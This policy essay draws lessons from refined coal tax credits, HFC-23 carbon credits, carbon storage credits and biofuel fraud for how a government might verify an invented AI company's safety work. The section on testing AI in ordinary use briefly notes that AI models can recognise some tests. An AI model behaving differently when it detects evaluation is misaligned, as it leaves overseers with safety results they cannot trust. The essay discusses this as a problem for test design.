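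### How the coal credit worked

Refiners usually work beside a power plant, where they spray the coal with calcium bromide and cement kiln dust before it reaches the boiler. When the coal burns, the bromide turns its mercury into a form that the plant's pollution controls can trap. Refiners say the treatment also cuts emissions of sulphur dioxide, which damages the lungs, and nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and acid rain.

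Congress created the refined coal credit in 2004. A producer had to show that its coal cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, and of either sulphur dioxide or mercury, by 20% each. The treatment also had to raise the coal's market value by at least 50%. Few producers claimed the credit, probably because they would have had to persuade power plants to pay that much more for coal. In 2008 Congress dropped the market-value rule for new facilities and raised the required cut in sulphur dioxide or mercury to 40%.

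Annual claims then grew from $9 million for 2010 to about $1.6 billion for 2019, according to GAO's *Refined Coal Production Tax Credit* (2021). Producers claimed about $8.9 billion in all.

Without the market-value rule, refiners could in effect pay power plants to take the coal. A refiner typically bought coal from the plant at cost, treated it, and sold it back for $0.75 to $2 a ton less. A refiner that treated 3 million tons a year and gave a discount of $1 a ton would lose $3 million on the sale and collect $21 million in credits. The treatment equipment cost about $4 million to $6 million to build.

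The old market-value rule required refiners to find a buyer who thought the treated coal was worth more. Once Congress dropped it, the government had to rely on the emissions test alone. A similar rule would not suit AI safety research, because the main reason to subsidise such research is that customers won't pay for it. A government that paid for safety results would therefore depend just as heavily on its tests.

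### Three permitted tests

The IRS's *Production Tax Credit for Refined Coal* (2010) gave producers three ways to prove that their coal was cleaner:

1. In a field test, the producer burned treated and untreated coal in a full-size commercial boiler fitted with continuous emissions monitors. The boiler had to run steadily for at least three hours, at 90% of full load or more, and under the same operating conditions for both coals.
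2. In a pilot test, the producer burned both coals in a small furnace. It had to establish that the result accurately measured the cut a full-size boiler would achieve.
3. In a laboratory analysis, the producer measured the sulphur or mercury in both coals and used modelling to predict the nitrogen oxides. This was little use for coal treated with bromide, which leaves the mercury in the coal and makes it easier to trap later.

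An independent licensed engineer had to verify any field or pilot test. The IRS promised not to ask for more proof of the reduction after a field test, but reserved the right to ask after a pilot test. Almost all investors still chose to pay a laboratory for pilot tests, according to the Reuters article *Little lab on the prairie is a gold mine* (McLaughlin, 2018). GAO reviewed 82 private rulings, in which the IRS tells a taxpayer how the law applies to its plans. In 65, the producer had asked the IRS to accept its pilot tests.

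Producers told GAO that they used pilot tests because they couldn't hold conditions constant at a power plant. A plant's emissions depend on how hard it is running, how hot the boiler is and which pollution controls are on. If a plant switches to refined coal in the same month it installs a new filter, its emissions will fall even if the coal makes no difference. One producer said that some plant operators refused field tests because they believed federal rules barred them from turning off their mercury controls. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the rules didn't require plants to keep the controls on continuously.

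The producers had good reason to want a controlled test, but a test in a small furnace is useful only if a large boiler behaves the same way.

A test result was valid for six months, or until the producer changed its process or the source of its coal. A producer that had changed neither could then renew the result without burning any coal, by showing that the sulphur and mercury content of both the feedstock and the refined coal was within 10% of the previous figures. This was evidence that the coal was similar, but not that any power plant had cut its emissions.

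### Ten passes for one power plant

Much of the testing took place at the University of North Dakota's Energy and Environmental Research Center, where technicians burned samples of up to a ton in a miniature boiler for a day. The centre reported earning about $5 million from this work in the 2015-16 fiscal year. The producers whose coal it tested paid for the work, so the centre was a kind of private verifier.

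The centre's results for Big Cajun II, a power plant in Louisiana, became public through a patent lawsuit. Dorsney (2024), in *Defendants’ Correspondence to the Honorable Christopher J. Burke*, sent the court a list of pilot tests on behalf of several refined coal companies. The coal for Big Cajun II passed all ten of its tests:

| Test completed | Cut in nitrogen oxides (20% needed) | Cut in mercury (40% needed) |
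|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 24.45% | 52.09% |
| May 2016 | 22.40% | 53.47% |
| October 2016 | 22.12% | 54.15% |
| August 2018 | 22.55% | 54.30% |
| February 2019 | 23.61% | 49.01% |
| August 2019 | 20.77% | 49.51% |
| February 2020 | 21.84% | 42.13% |
| July 2020 | 24.59% | 44.80% |
| January 2021 | 24.35% | 45.93% |
| July 2021 | 24.83% | 50.73% |

The recommended dose of chemicals was the same each time. The last seven results also appear, with the same dates and figures, in the list for Labadie, another power plant. Both plants burned coal from the same region, so the companies apparently used one set of tests for both. The documents cover nine plants and list 103 results, all of them passes, with cuts in nitrogen oxides of between 20.6% and 24.9%.

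There may be nothing improper about this. Producers had years to find a dose that worked in the miniature boiler, and they had no reason to use much more than they needed. The list gives only the dose the centre recommended for the credit, so it wouldn't include any failed trials at other doses. But when everyone passes a test by a few percentage points, the government learns little about which power plants became cleaner. Big Cajun II's supplier produced about 25.7 million tons of refined coal, worth roughly $180 million in credits at $7 a ton.

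GAO found reasons to doubt that the pilot results would hold at full scale. Staff at a testing facility said their tests typically ranged in scale from 1:10,000 to more than 1:100,000. Department of Energy officials said the effect of refined coal on mercury was poorly understood, particularly at scales beyond 1:10. An industry group said a small furnace doesn't reproduce the rapid cooling of exhaust gas in a large plant.

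Producers also told the facility how to treat the coal and how to burn it. The facility could adjust its boiler to match a particular power plant, but it didn't check whether the plant used the conditions the producer specified.

The IRS had little ability to notice a mismatch. The office that issued private rulings did not consistently have engineers available, and a senior official told GAO that reviewers largely had to accept what producers said. In one ruling, the IRS wrote that the taxpayer "understands" that one of its additives "is believed to" capture nitrogen oxides. Producers made their statements under penalty of perjury, but a producer could honestly report a pilot result that poorly predicted emissions from its customer's boiler.

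The IRS had selected only 26 returns for possible audit since 2010. In some of those audits, its engineers compared pilot results with data from power plants. The agency couldn't readily count how many producers relied on pilot tests, because producers attached the details to their tax returns as images that staff couldn't search.

### What happened at the power plants

In *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?*, economists Prest and Krupnick (2019) of the research institute Resources for the Future compared emissions from treated and untreated coal in ordinary use. They used monthly data from 2016 to 2018 on 639 boilers at 287 plants, which burned more than 90% of the coal in the US power sector.

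For each pollutant, they estimated how many pounds a boiler emitted per unit of heat from each fuel. The cut due to refining is then:

cut = 1 − (emissions rate with refined coal ÷ emissions rate with ordinary coal)

For example, boilers with nitrogen oxide controls emitted 0.123 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million British thermal units of refined coal, about 12% less than the 0.140 pounds they emitted with ordinary coal. Prest and Krupnick made separate estimates for boilers with and without pollution controls, so that they wouldn't attribute a reduction caused by a new filter to the refined coal. They also allowed for lasting differences between boilers, such as age and design.

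| Pollutant | Required cut | Average in the Big Cajun II pilot tests | Cut at US boilers with controls for that pollutant | Cut at US boilers without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 20% | 23.2% | 12.5% | 59.9% |
| Sulphur dioxide | 40%, unless mercury qualifies | Not listed | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Mercury | 40%, unless sulphur dioxide qualifies | 49.6% | 24.1% | 2.9% |

The 59.9% figure comes from a single plant, because almost all the others had nitrogen oxide controls. Neither cut in sulphur dioxide was statistically significant. Mercury fell substantially only at boilers with mercury controls, as expected from the chemistry. More than half of the monthly mercury records came from boilers without these controls.

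Plants that chose refined coal might have differed from the others in some way the data didn't capture, so Prest and Krupnick repeated the analysis for the 78 boilers that had burned both kinds of coal. With controls, nitrogen oxides fell by 15.5%, sulphur dioxide by 2.7% and mercury by 28.2%. The nitrogen oxide reduction was close enough to the 20% target that the boilers might have met it on average, but they clearly missed the targets for sulphur dioxide and mercury.

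Some plants may have met the targets even if the average did not. Prest and Krupnick had enough data to estimate the cut in nitrogen oxides at 47 individual boilers, and fewer than a fifth of them reached 20%. One boiler met the target for sulphur dioxide and another met the target for mercury, but neither met the target for nitrogen oxides. At one Midwestern plant that switched to refined coal in November 2016, nitrogen oxides rose by 10% and mercury by nearly 60%, even though the plant had not changed its pollution controls or the quality of its coal.

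An earlier Reuters analysis had suggested the same thing. Global News' *‘Clean’ coal is a dirty polluter despite claims it’s eco-friendly* reports that the analysis found 22 of 56 plants emitted more nitrogen oxides in 2017, with refined coal, than in 2009 without it. The National Mining Association blamed emissions trading, which lets a plant buy pollution allowances when they are cheaper than running its controls. The owner of the New Madrid plant in Missouri, where the nitrogen oxide rate had almost quadrupled, said it had sometimes done this. Comparing two years can't separate such decisions from the effect of the coal, so the study of individual boilers is better evidence.

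### Legal compliance and real benefit

Prest and Krupnick distinguish two questions about the credit. The legal question is whether refined coal cuts emissions by the required amount when nothing changes except the fuel and any adjustments directly due to it. The economic question is whether emissions fall by that much once all the effects of using the coal are counted.

Suppose refined coal cuts a boiler's nitrogen oxides by 20%, and the plant then saves money by running its other pollution controls less. If the plant's total emissions stay the same, the coal's producer may still qualify for the credit even though the air is no cleaner.

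The smokestack data are better suited to the economic question. Prest and Krupnick looked for signs that plants had cut back on other controls or switched to dirtier coal, and found no clear evidence of either. They therefore think both questions probably have the same answer, but accept that their results may not meet the legal standard for refusing a credit. The IRS's standard field test also measures pollution before the exhaust reaches any control equipment, where few data exist, so a producer could argue that smokestack readings measure something different from what the test does.

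Even full compliance might not have been worth the money. Prest and Krupnick put the cost to society at about $7 a ton, made up of roughly $5 for refining and $2 for the economic harm done by raising the taxes. They valued the benefits, mainly fewer early deaths from air pollution, under three assumptions:

- With the cuts they estimated, the benefits were about $3.80 a ton.
- If plants had met the targets for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, the benefits would have been about $30 a ton.
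- If plants had met the targets for nitrogen oxides and mercury, the benefits would have been about $1.80 a ton.

Nearly all the potential benefit was in cutting sulphur dioxide, but the law let producers qualify by cutting mercury instead, and most did because it was easier. Refined coal also helped power plants comply with new federal limits on mercury, so the credit partly paid for cuts that the plants had to make anyway. If an AI subsidy accepted any one of several safety tests, Northmere would likewise pick the one that was cheapest to pass.

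The published version of the study, *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?* (2020), estimated that the costs were more than seven times the benefits, partly because the subsidy kept some coal plants open longer, so they burned more coal. In a later article in Resources, their institute's magazine, the economists added that at plants burning refined coal, the harm from extra carbon dioxide outweighed the benefits of cleaner air. Supporters of the credit saw keeping coal plants open longer as an advantage. They argued that the credit helped the environment, supported a struggling industry and lowered power prices, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. senators target $1 billion a year*.

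The emissions tests measured only the named pollutants, so they also missed a new hazard. Bromide from Duke Energy's plants in North Carolina reached rivers and lakes that supply more than a million people, and it reacted with chlorine in treated drinking water to form chemicals linked to cancer. After Duke stopped using refined coal there in 2015, bromide in the nearby Catawba River fell by about 75%.

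In June 2019 three senators asked the IRS to require field tests. *Refined coal credits draw fire* (Martin, 2019) reports that the IRS was reluctant to rewrite the rules for a credit that had nearly expired. GAO published its report two weeks before the credit was due to end, and found that no agency had reviewed whether the credit achieved its purpose. Congress didn't renew the credit, so producers couldn't claim it for coal made after 2021. The Treasury, the IRS and the EPA have since told GAO that they plan no further action.

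### Factories that made more waste to destroy

Companies received money for refined coal that delivered a smaller benefit than their tests suggested. Carbon credits for destroying the gas HFC-23 had a worse flaw, because factories could earn more by producing more of the gas to destroy.

HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a factory could earn thousands of credits by destroying one tonne. Countries and companies bought these credits to meet their climate targets. The income could exceed the cost of destroying the gas, and even the cost of making HCFC-22, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015).

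Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of a useful chemical and 20 tonnes of waste gas. If it gets 10,000 credits for each tonne of waste gas it destroys and sells them at €10 each, it earns €2 million by destroying all of it. If it runs the process badly and makes 169 tonnes of waste gas, it earns €16.9 million.

Those waste figures match what happened at one Russian plant. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines Russian factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. It compares how much waste gas each factory generated before and after it could earn more credits by generating more. Waste rose to unprecedented levels in every project.

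Waste SF6 at the HaloPolymer plant in Perm rose from 2% of useful SF6 production before the credits to 16.9% during 2008–2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The output of useful products didn't rise to match, so growing demand can't explain the extra waste. The study had no similar factories outside the scheme for comparison. A technical fault could raise waste at one plant, but every project is unlikely to have developed one just when waste became valuable. The companies didn't respond to requests for comment.

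Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 million and 33 million extra credits. A credit was worth more than €20 in 2008 but less than €1 by 2015, so the value of the extra credits depends heavily on when the plants sold them. The extra credits harmed the climate because each one allowed a buyer to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in return for a reduction that hadn't happened.

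An international committee could supervise such projects only if the host country asked it to. Schneider said just 3% of the credits in this scheme came from projects the committee supervised. Host governments supervised the rest and had little reason to be strict, since a factory in their country received the money and the harm was spread across the world.

Similar problems had already appeared in the Clean Development Mechanism, a larger UN scheme for developing countries. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) proposed basing credits on an ambitious fixed benchmark instead of the amount of waste each factory made. If the benchmark were 1% of production, a factory making 1,000 tonnes of its main product could earn credits for destroying at most 10 tonnes of waste, so making more waste than that would earn it no extra credits. The UN revised its method for HFC-23 projects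 in 2011, and the European Union barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from 2013.

### Testing AI systems in ordinary use

An AI safety test can differ from ordinary use much as a pilot furnace differs from a power plant. Northmere might demonstrate a training method on a small research model and then claim a subsidy for a product hundreds of times larger. It might test the model in short conversations, while its customers give it long tasks, access to their files and the ability to run programs. It might also update the product every few weeks while relying on a test of an old version. AI models can also recognise some tests, and some safety scores rise simply because a model is more capable.

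The inspector, not Northmere, should therefore choose the test conditions, based on a sample of how customers use the product. The test should cover the version on sale, with the same tools and instructions, and Northmere should have to repeat it after any important change. If a producer's coal always passed by a few percentage points, the IRS could have asked to see the same result at the customer's plant. A government could likewise hold back part of a subsidy until it had data from real use.

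AI companies could test a new safeguard the way software companies already test changes, by giving the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another group over the same period. This would address an objection they might raise, as coal producers did, that they can't hold conditions constant in real use. Users may ask more dangerous questions one month than the next, so a fall in harmful answers doesn't prove that a new safeguard worked.

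Suppose a new safeguard cuts harmful answers by 40% in Northmere's own tests. The company then tries it on a million randomly chosen conversations and leaves another million unchanged. Reviewers who don't know which version produced each answer find 440 harmful answers with the safeguard and 500 without it. That is a 12% cut, just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The government would learn that the safeguard probably works, but much less well than the company's tests suggested.

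Prest and Krupnick recommended something similar for new coal claimants, who could have run controlled experiments at their plants. Such experiments would be easier for an AI company, although reviewers would need rules to protect users' privacy. A random trial wouldn't suit a safeguard against rare disasters, such as help with a biological weapon, because even a million conversations might include no real attempt to get that help. For those risks the government would still need artificial tests, and it should pay for the work of testing instead of the score.

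### Paying for repairs

The HFC-23 credits are a warning against paying AI companies for each danger they remove. Suppose the government paid Northmere $50,000 for every dangerous behaviour it found and fixed in its models, and each repair cost $20,000. The company would make a profit of $300,000 on a carefully trained model with 10 such behaviours and $3 million on a rushed one with 100.

This is profitable because of the rate of payment. A credit for 25% of the cost would pay only $5,000 towards each $20,000 repair, so Northmere would lose $15,000 on every flaw it created. A credit for part of the cost is therefore safer than a bounty, but it would still make a riskier model cheaper to release, because taxpayers would cover a quarter of the cost of its safeguards.

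A fixed benchmark would be harder to set for AI than for a chemical factory. Engineers know roughly how much waste a well-run plant produces, but nobody knows how many dangerous behaviours to expect from a new model. The number found also depends on how hard the testers look, so a benchmark based on past discoveries would reward a company that had searched carelessly before the subsidy began.

Congress could instead refuse to pay for repairing flaws that a company knowingly introduced or could have prevented with standard precautions. It would need an exception for experiments in which researchers deliberately train a small model to deceive so that they can study it. Those researchers also create a hazard, but they gain nothing by making it worse than the experiment requires if the government pays part of the study's cost and the company never releases the model.

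## The US carbon storage credit: monitoring plans and repayment

The United States also pays companies to bury carbon dioxide, through the section 45Q tax credit. A refined coal producer could qualify with a test in a small furnace, but a company that claims this credit has to monitor the site where the gas is buried, normally under a plan approved by the EPA. If the gas escapes, the company may have to repay the credit. An AI safety subsidy could use similar rules. But from 2010 to 2019 companies without an approved plan claimed most of the money, and the EPA now proposes to stop collecting the reports the credit relies on.

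### How the credit works

Congress created the credit in 2008. It originally paid $20 for each metric ton of carbon dioxide stored underground, or $10 if the company injected the gas into an oil field to push out more oil and left the gas there. White & Case's *IRS expands and extends safe harbor for reporting storage of carbon oxide* (2026) gives the current basic rate as $17 a ton, which rises to $85 if the company meets rules on wages and apprenticeships. A company can claim the credit for 12 years after its capture equipment starts operating. At $85 a ton, a plant that stored a million tons a year would earn about $1 billion over that period.

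IRS's *Safe Harbor for the Credit for Carbon Oxide Sequestration under Section 45Q* sets out what a storage site needs. One requirement is a well permit, which protects drinking water. Another is a monitoring, reporting and verification plan, which the EPA approves for that particular site. Each year the operator must look for leaks and calculate how much gas it has stored. In simplified form, the calculation is:

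carbon dioxide stored = amount injected − amount that leaked or came back up with oil

An operator that injected 100,000 tons and lost 300 would report 99,700. The EPA checks each report for errors, asks the operator to explain or correct anything doubtful, and publishes the data that aren't confidential.

This is a form of expert certification, since the IRS can rely on the EPA to assess the geology. It goes further than the orphan drug scheme because the EPA keeps checking every year. Since 2021, oil recovery projects have been able to follow an international standard instead, with an independent engineer or geologist certifying their figures every year.

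### Credits claimed without a plan

In November 2019 Senator Robert Menendez asked why the credits companies had claimed didn't match the carbon they had reported to the EPA as stored. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2020), which oversees the IRS, replied the following April that some companies had claimed the credit without meeting the EPA's requirements.

From 2010 to 2019, 672 taxpayers claimed just over $1 billion in credits, and ten of them accounted for 99.9% of it. Those ten claimed $893.9 million, or 87% of the total, while they had no approved monitoring plan. Only three of the ten had one by the time of the review.

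The IRS had already concentrated on these large claimants. Their claims without a plan appeared on 25 tax returns. The IRS had examined 17 of these and refused the credit completely on 14. It had disallowed about $531 million, leaving about $363 million that it either hadn't examined or hadn't refused. The inspector general wrote that the IRS would have to examine every claimant to make sure they all complied. Examining claims of $1,500 would hardly be worthwhile, but a government with only a few large claimants, as an AI credit might have, could examine each one.

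These figures show that verification was missing, not that companies failed to store the carbon. A company could have buried every ton without ever asking the EPA to approve a monitoring plan, and one that used the gas to recover oil had a commercial reason to inject it anyway. According to Steptoe's *Government Issues Much Anticipated Guidance on the Carbon Sequestration Credit*, there was also some doubt about what claimants had to do, because the IRS issued its main guidance in 2009, while the EPA was still writing its reporting rules.

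Still, the IRS was right to refuse the credits. Without an approved plan, the government had no good way to know how much gas had stayed underground. If it had paid anyway, other companies would have had little reason to spend money on monitoring. Northmere would be in a similar position if it had run its red-team tests but kept no record of them.

### How the mismatch became visible

Tax returns are confidential, so the public couldn't see who had claimed the credit. But Congress had limited the original credit to 75 million tons in total, so the IRS had to count the tons claimed. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2021) explains that the agency publishes the number of tons claimed each year. When it disallows a claim, it makes those tons available to other companies.

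The EPA published the approved plans and the volumes that operators reported, so anyone could compare the total claimed with the total reported, even without knowing the claimants' names. The inspector general could also see the names, and checked the ten largest claimants against the EPA's list. The inspector general rejected the innocent explanation that the gap came from audits still in progress.

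IRS examiners could have made the same comparison years earlier, because the plans were on a public website and were detailed enough to check against a tax return. But no rule or agreement required the IRS to tell the EPA who had claimed the credit, for how many tons or for how much money. Neither the IRS manual nor the instructions for the tax form suggested that examiners contact the EPA, and an examiner who wanted to speak to EPA staff had to follow the procedure for approaching third parties. A company that lost its credit in an audit didn't have to correct its earlier reports to the EPA either.

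The separation was understandable because the law protects tax records and the EPA's reporting programme was mainly for industrial emissions, not for policing a tax credit. The two agencies that run Australia's research incentive also sometimes failed to share information.

Treasury's 2021 rules made the comparison easier. A company that pays another firm to store its gas must now identify the storage site on its tax return, including the site's ID number in the EPA's reporting system. If the company leaves out required information, it can't claim the credit for gas stored under that contract in that year.

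An AI subsidy could use project numbers in the same way. A government AI institute would number each project it approved and publish a list of the projects and their budgets. If the institute had approved $25 million of Northmere's projects and the company claimed $40 million, a tax inspector with no knowledge of AI would notice the unapproved $15 million. The government could also publish the total claimed each year, so that outsiders could compare it with the total approved. Checking claims against project numbers wouldn't reveal relabelling within an approved project, but it would have exposed most of the carbon claims in the inspector general's letter.

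### Repayment when gas escapes

Recapture applies when carbon dioxide that has already earned a credit leaks into the atmosphere. The operator has to measure the leak, and under the international standard for oil projects, an independent engineer or geologist must certify that the measurement followed sound engineering principles.

Treasury first proposed to reach back five years. EY's *Final IRC Section 45Q regulations on carbon oxide sequestration clarify requirements* (2021) reports that the final rules cut this to three but kept the basic approach. JD Supra describes that approach as "last in, first out", which means that the government reclaims the newest credits first:

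1. The leaked tons cancel the credit for gas stored in the year when the company discovers the leak.
2. Any remaining tons count against the previous year's credits, then the year before that, as far back as the rule allows.
3. The company adds the credits it must repay to its tax bill for the current year.

Take an invented company, Calder Carbon, that stores 100,000 tons a year at $85 a ton and finds a leak in its sixth year. Ignoring inflation, it would face these costs:

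| Year of storage | Leak of 250,000 tons | Leak of 500,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | Loses new credit of $8.5 million | Loses new credit of $8.5 million |
| Fifth | Repays $8.5 million | Repays $8.5 million |
| Fourth | Repays $4.25 million | Repays $8.5 million |
| Third | Nothing | Repays $8.5 million |
| First and second | Nothing | Beyond the three-year limit |
| Total cost | $21.25 million | $34 million |

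After the larger leak, Calder keeps $8.5 million for 100,000 tons that are now in the air. The five-year rule would have recovered that money too.

The order of repayment matters as much as the time limit. If the rule had treated the oldest gas as the first to leak, the 250,000 tons would have come from Calder's first two years and half of its third. Only the last 50,000 tons would have fallen within the three-year limit, so Calder would have repaid $4.25 million and kept its new credit. Reclaiming the newest credits first therefore partly makes up for the weakness of a short limit.

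The repayment rule doesn't help once a company has stopped claiming the credit, because the repayment period soon ends. In Tax Notes' *Consortium Focuses on Recapture Issues in Sequestration Credit Regs*, a critic of the proposed rules imagined a company that stores a million tons in 2026 and collects $50 million. If all the gas leaked out in 2032, the company would keep the whole sum, even under the proposed five-year repayment period. Under the final rules, it could keep the money after a leak in 2030. The critic also objected to excusing companies for leaks caused by volcanoes or terrorist attacks, since the public would then bear the risk of a badly chosen site.

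The taxpayer that claimed the credit, normally the owner of the capture equipment, has to repay it. According to Davis Graham & Stubbs' *Treasury Issues Final Regulations on Section 45Q Tax Credits for Carbon Capture*, the owner can hire another firm to store the gas but remains subject to recapture. The owner can also transfer the credit. The National Law Review notes that the proposed rules required storage contracts to make the storage firm report leaks promptly. Without such a clause, a firm paid to store gas might be slow to tell its customer that the gas had escaped.

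Companies that capture carbon wanted limits on repayment. The Carbon Capture Coalition (2019), an industry group, argued that recapture could be a significant barrier to financing new projects. Mayer Brown's *IRS Issues Final Carbon Capture Regulations* (2021) called the shorter period one of several investor-friendly changes. The companies' concern was reasonable, because a bank that lends to Calder needs to know the most Calder could have to repay. But a slow leak may take more than three years to find, and with a short limit the public pays for credits the company no longer has to repay.

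Recapture also works only if somebody finds the leak. The operator does the monitoring, and its customer may lose millions of dollars if the operator finds one. A repayment rule therefore makes a good monitoring plan more important, even for something as easy to define as escaping gas.

### The EPA's proposal to end reporting

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, including the reports from carbon storage sites (Federal Register, 2025). About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and injection sites report to the programme each year. The EPA said the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment" (quoted in ESG Post, *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*, 2026).

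Treasury had written the EPA's requirements into its own rules for the credit. If the reports ended, companies that stored gas permanently outside oil recovery projects would have no recognised way to qualify. The Carbon Capture Coalition raised the problem with Treasury on December 10, 2025, and nine days later the IRS announced Notice 2026-1 (IRS, 2025).

The notice created a safe harbour, a set of steps that the IRS accepts as compliance. It would apply if the EPA hadn't opened its electronic reporting system for 2025 by June 10, 2026. A company could then prepare the usual annual report and give it to an engineer or geologist instead of the EPA. The engineer or geologist had to hold a state registration or certificate, swear to be independent of the company, and certify under penalty of perjury that the report was accurate and complete. The storage also had to comply with the EPA's rules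 as they stood on December 31, 2025.

The notice left out oil recovery projects and didn't explain how to measure leaks for recapture of the credit. In February the Carbon Capture Coalition (2026) told Treasury that several eligibility questions remained unresolved.

Treasury answered some of them on August 14 with Notice 2026-50. Steptoe (2026) explains that the safe harbour now covers oil recovery projects that follow the EPA's rules, and that companies can use the certified report to calculate leaks. The safe harbour applies to any year for which the EPA fails to open its reporting system by the following March 31, and it will last until the end of the year in which Treasury publishes further guidance.

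Meanwhile, the EPA kept postponing its own decision. In February it moved the deadline for 2025 reports from March 31 to October 30, 2026. In *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), the EPA said it expected to settle the programme's future by July. It didn't, and on October 8 it moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, saying it was still reassessing the programme and needed more time to consider comments (EPA, 2026). By early December it had neither ended the programme nor required anyone to report for 2025.

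Because of the delay, a company can claim the credit before it reports the evidence to the EPA. A corporation that uses the calendar year had to file its 2025 tax return by mid-October 2026, even with an extension, about five months before its EPA report was due. The EPA usually publishes its data seven or eight months after the reporting deadline. On that schedule, the public wouldn't see the 2025 figures until October or November 2027.

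### When the public verifier withdraws

Treasury has kept the credit available by letting a private certifier do part of the EPA's job. This protects companies that built storage sites expecting to claim the credit for 12 years. Checking meter readings against a published standard is a fairly well-defined task for an engineer, and the inspector general suggested in 2020 that a method other than the EPA's might help the IRS monitor compliance.

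Under the safe harbour, the company keeps the certified report in its own files, where the IRS can request it but the public can't see it. If the EPA's data disappeared, a senator could no longer compare the amount of carbon companies claimed credits for with the amount they reported. The claimant also chooses the certifier, and private auditors have missed large frauds in the market for biofuel credits.

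The safe harbour also doesn't help new sites, because it covers only sites with an EPA-approved monitoring plan and doesn't authorise anyone else to approve one. If the EPA stopped approving plans, a new site outside the oil industry could get a well permit and still be unable to claim the credit. Some states issue these permits themselves, but that doesn't let them approve monitoring plans. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) describes states expanding their own reporting programmes, which might preserve some data but wouldn't replace the EPA's approval. Treasury has asked whether a newer international standard, ISO 27914:2026, could replace the EPA's rules.

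An AI credit that relied on a government AI institute could lose its verifier just as easily. A new administration might close the institute, cut its staff or give it other priorities. The US Commerce Department has already renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

If approvals stopped, the AI safety credit would also collapse sooner than the carbon storage credit. A carbon storage site can operate for years under one approved plan, so protecting existing plans lets most current claimants keep claiming the credit. AI research projects are much shorter. If the institute stopped approving projects in January and Northmere's typically lasted a year, Northmere would have almost no approved work left by the following January.

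Freezing the rules would also work badly. A 2025 method for measuring carbon dioxide will still work in 2028 because the gas will behave the same way, but a 2025 list of jailbreak tests might reveal very little about a model released in 2028. A certifier who followed that list exactly would then approve work of little value.

Congress could reduce the risk by giving the institute a legal duty to certify research and a separate budget for that work. The carbon credit was vulnerable partly because it relied on a reporting programme with thousands of other participants, so a decision about factories and power plants also threatened the evidence for the credit. Congress could also name a successor in advance, such as a national laboratory, and require the institute to deposit its approved plans and reports with another agency.

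If no successor was ready, the government would have to choose between pausing new approvals and letting companies hire their own certifiers. A pause would hurt honest companies, especially small ones that had already recruited staff for a project. But an immediate switch to certifiers chosen by the companies would give those companies with doubtful claims a reason to lobby for the institute's closure. A reasonable compromise would be to honour existing approvals until those projects ended, with the IRS checking the spending, and to accept no new projects until another public body could review them.

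## Biofuel credits and the private auditors who verified them

Under the safe harbour for carbon storage, a company can hire an engineer to certify how much gas it has buried. The US market in biofuel credits has relied on private auditors for longer. In 2014 one of them verified more than 71 million fraudulent credits, even though it had found strong signs of fraud in its own investigation.

### How the credits work

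The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires companies that refine or import gasoline and diesel to account for a quota of renewable fuel each year. They do this with tradable credits called Renewable Identification Numbers. EPA's *Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs) under the Renewable Fuel Standard Program* describes the credits as the programme's currency. A typical credit goes through four steps:

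1. A producer makes a batch of renewable fuel and reports it to the EPA's electronic system. Each gallon earns between 1 and 1.7 credits, depending on the fuel.
2. A company blends the fuel with ordinary gasoline or diesel. It can then detach the credits and sell them separately.
3. A refiner that hasn't blended enough renewable fuel itself buys credits to make up the difference.
4. The refiner retires the credits, which means it uses them to meet its quota and nobody can use them again.

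A refiner that buys only the credits never sees the fuel. In 2022, traders exchanged more than 25 billion credits worth about $38 billion, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023).

Refiners, not the government, pay for these credits. But biodiesel producers could also claim a federal tax credit, so a dishonest company could collect twice for the same falsely reported gallon.

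### Fuel that didn't exist and fuel counted twice

Rodney Hailey registered his Maryland company, Clean Green Fuel, with the EPA as a biodiesel producer and said it turned waste vegetable oil into fuel. NGT News reports that in 2010 he sold oil companies more than 35 million credits for $9 million. The credits represented 23 million gallons of biodiesel, none of which the company made.

A plant that had made 23 million gallons would have needed storage tanks, many trucks and a huge supply of used oil, so a single visit before Hailey sold his first credit could have stopped the fraud. Inspectors went to the company's headquarters in July 2010, after somebody complained that its credits were false. According to Waste Dive, the investigation began when a police detective heard that Hailey had many luxury cars parked outside his house.

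A judge sentenced Hailey to 151 months in prison and ordered him to pay $42.2 million to more than 20 companies, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. That is about $1.20 for each false credit, which he had sold for about 26 cents. The difference probably reflects what the buyers had to spend on replacements.

Washakie Renewable Energy, a Utah company, ran a much larger fraud. It advertised itself as a business that used cooking grease and cornstalks, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2023). EPA reports that from 2010 to 2018 the conspirators claimed more than $1 billion in fuel tax credits, and the IRS paid them more than $511 million.

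Washakie's method was harder to detect than Hailey's because it involved real fuel. DTN's *Biofuels Defendants' Sentence 83 Years* (2023) explains that the conspirators bought biodiesel from a producer that had already claimed the tax credit and the tradable credits for it. They exported this fuel, doctored the transport documents and brought it back disguised as raw material. An inspector who tested a sample could have found good biodiesel. The scheme resembles relabelling because Washakie lied about what the fuel was.

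Four members of the Kingston family, which owned and ran Washakie, pleaded guilty. A jury convicted their business partner, Lev Dermen, in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Finds Los Angeles Businessman Guilty in $1 Billion Biodiesel Tax Fraud*. In 2023 Dermen received 40 years in prison, and Jacob Kingston, the chief executive, received 18 years. Jacob's brother Isaiah received 12 years, his mother Rachel received seven, and his wife Sally received six.

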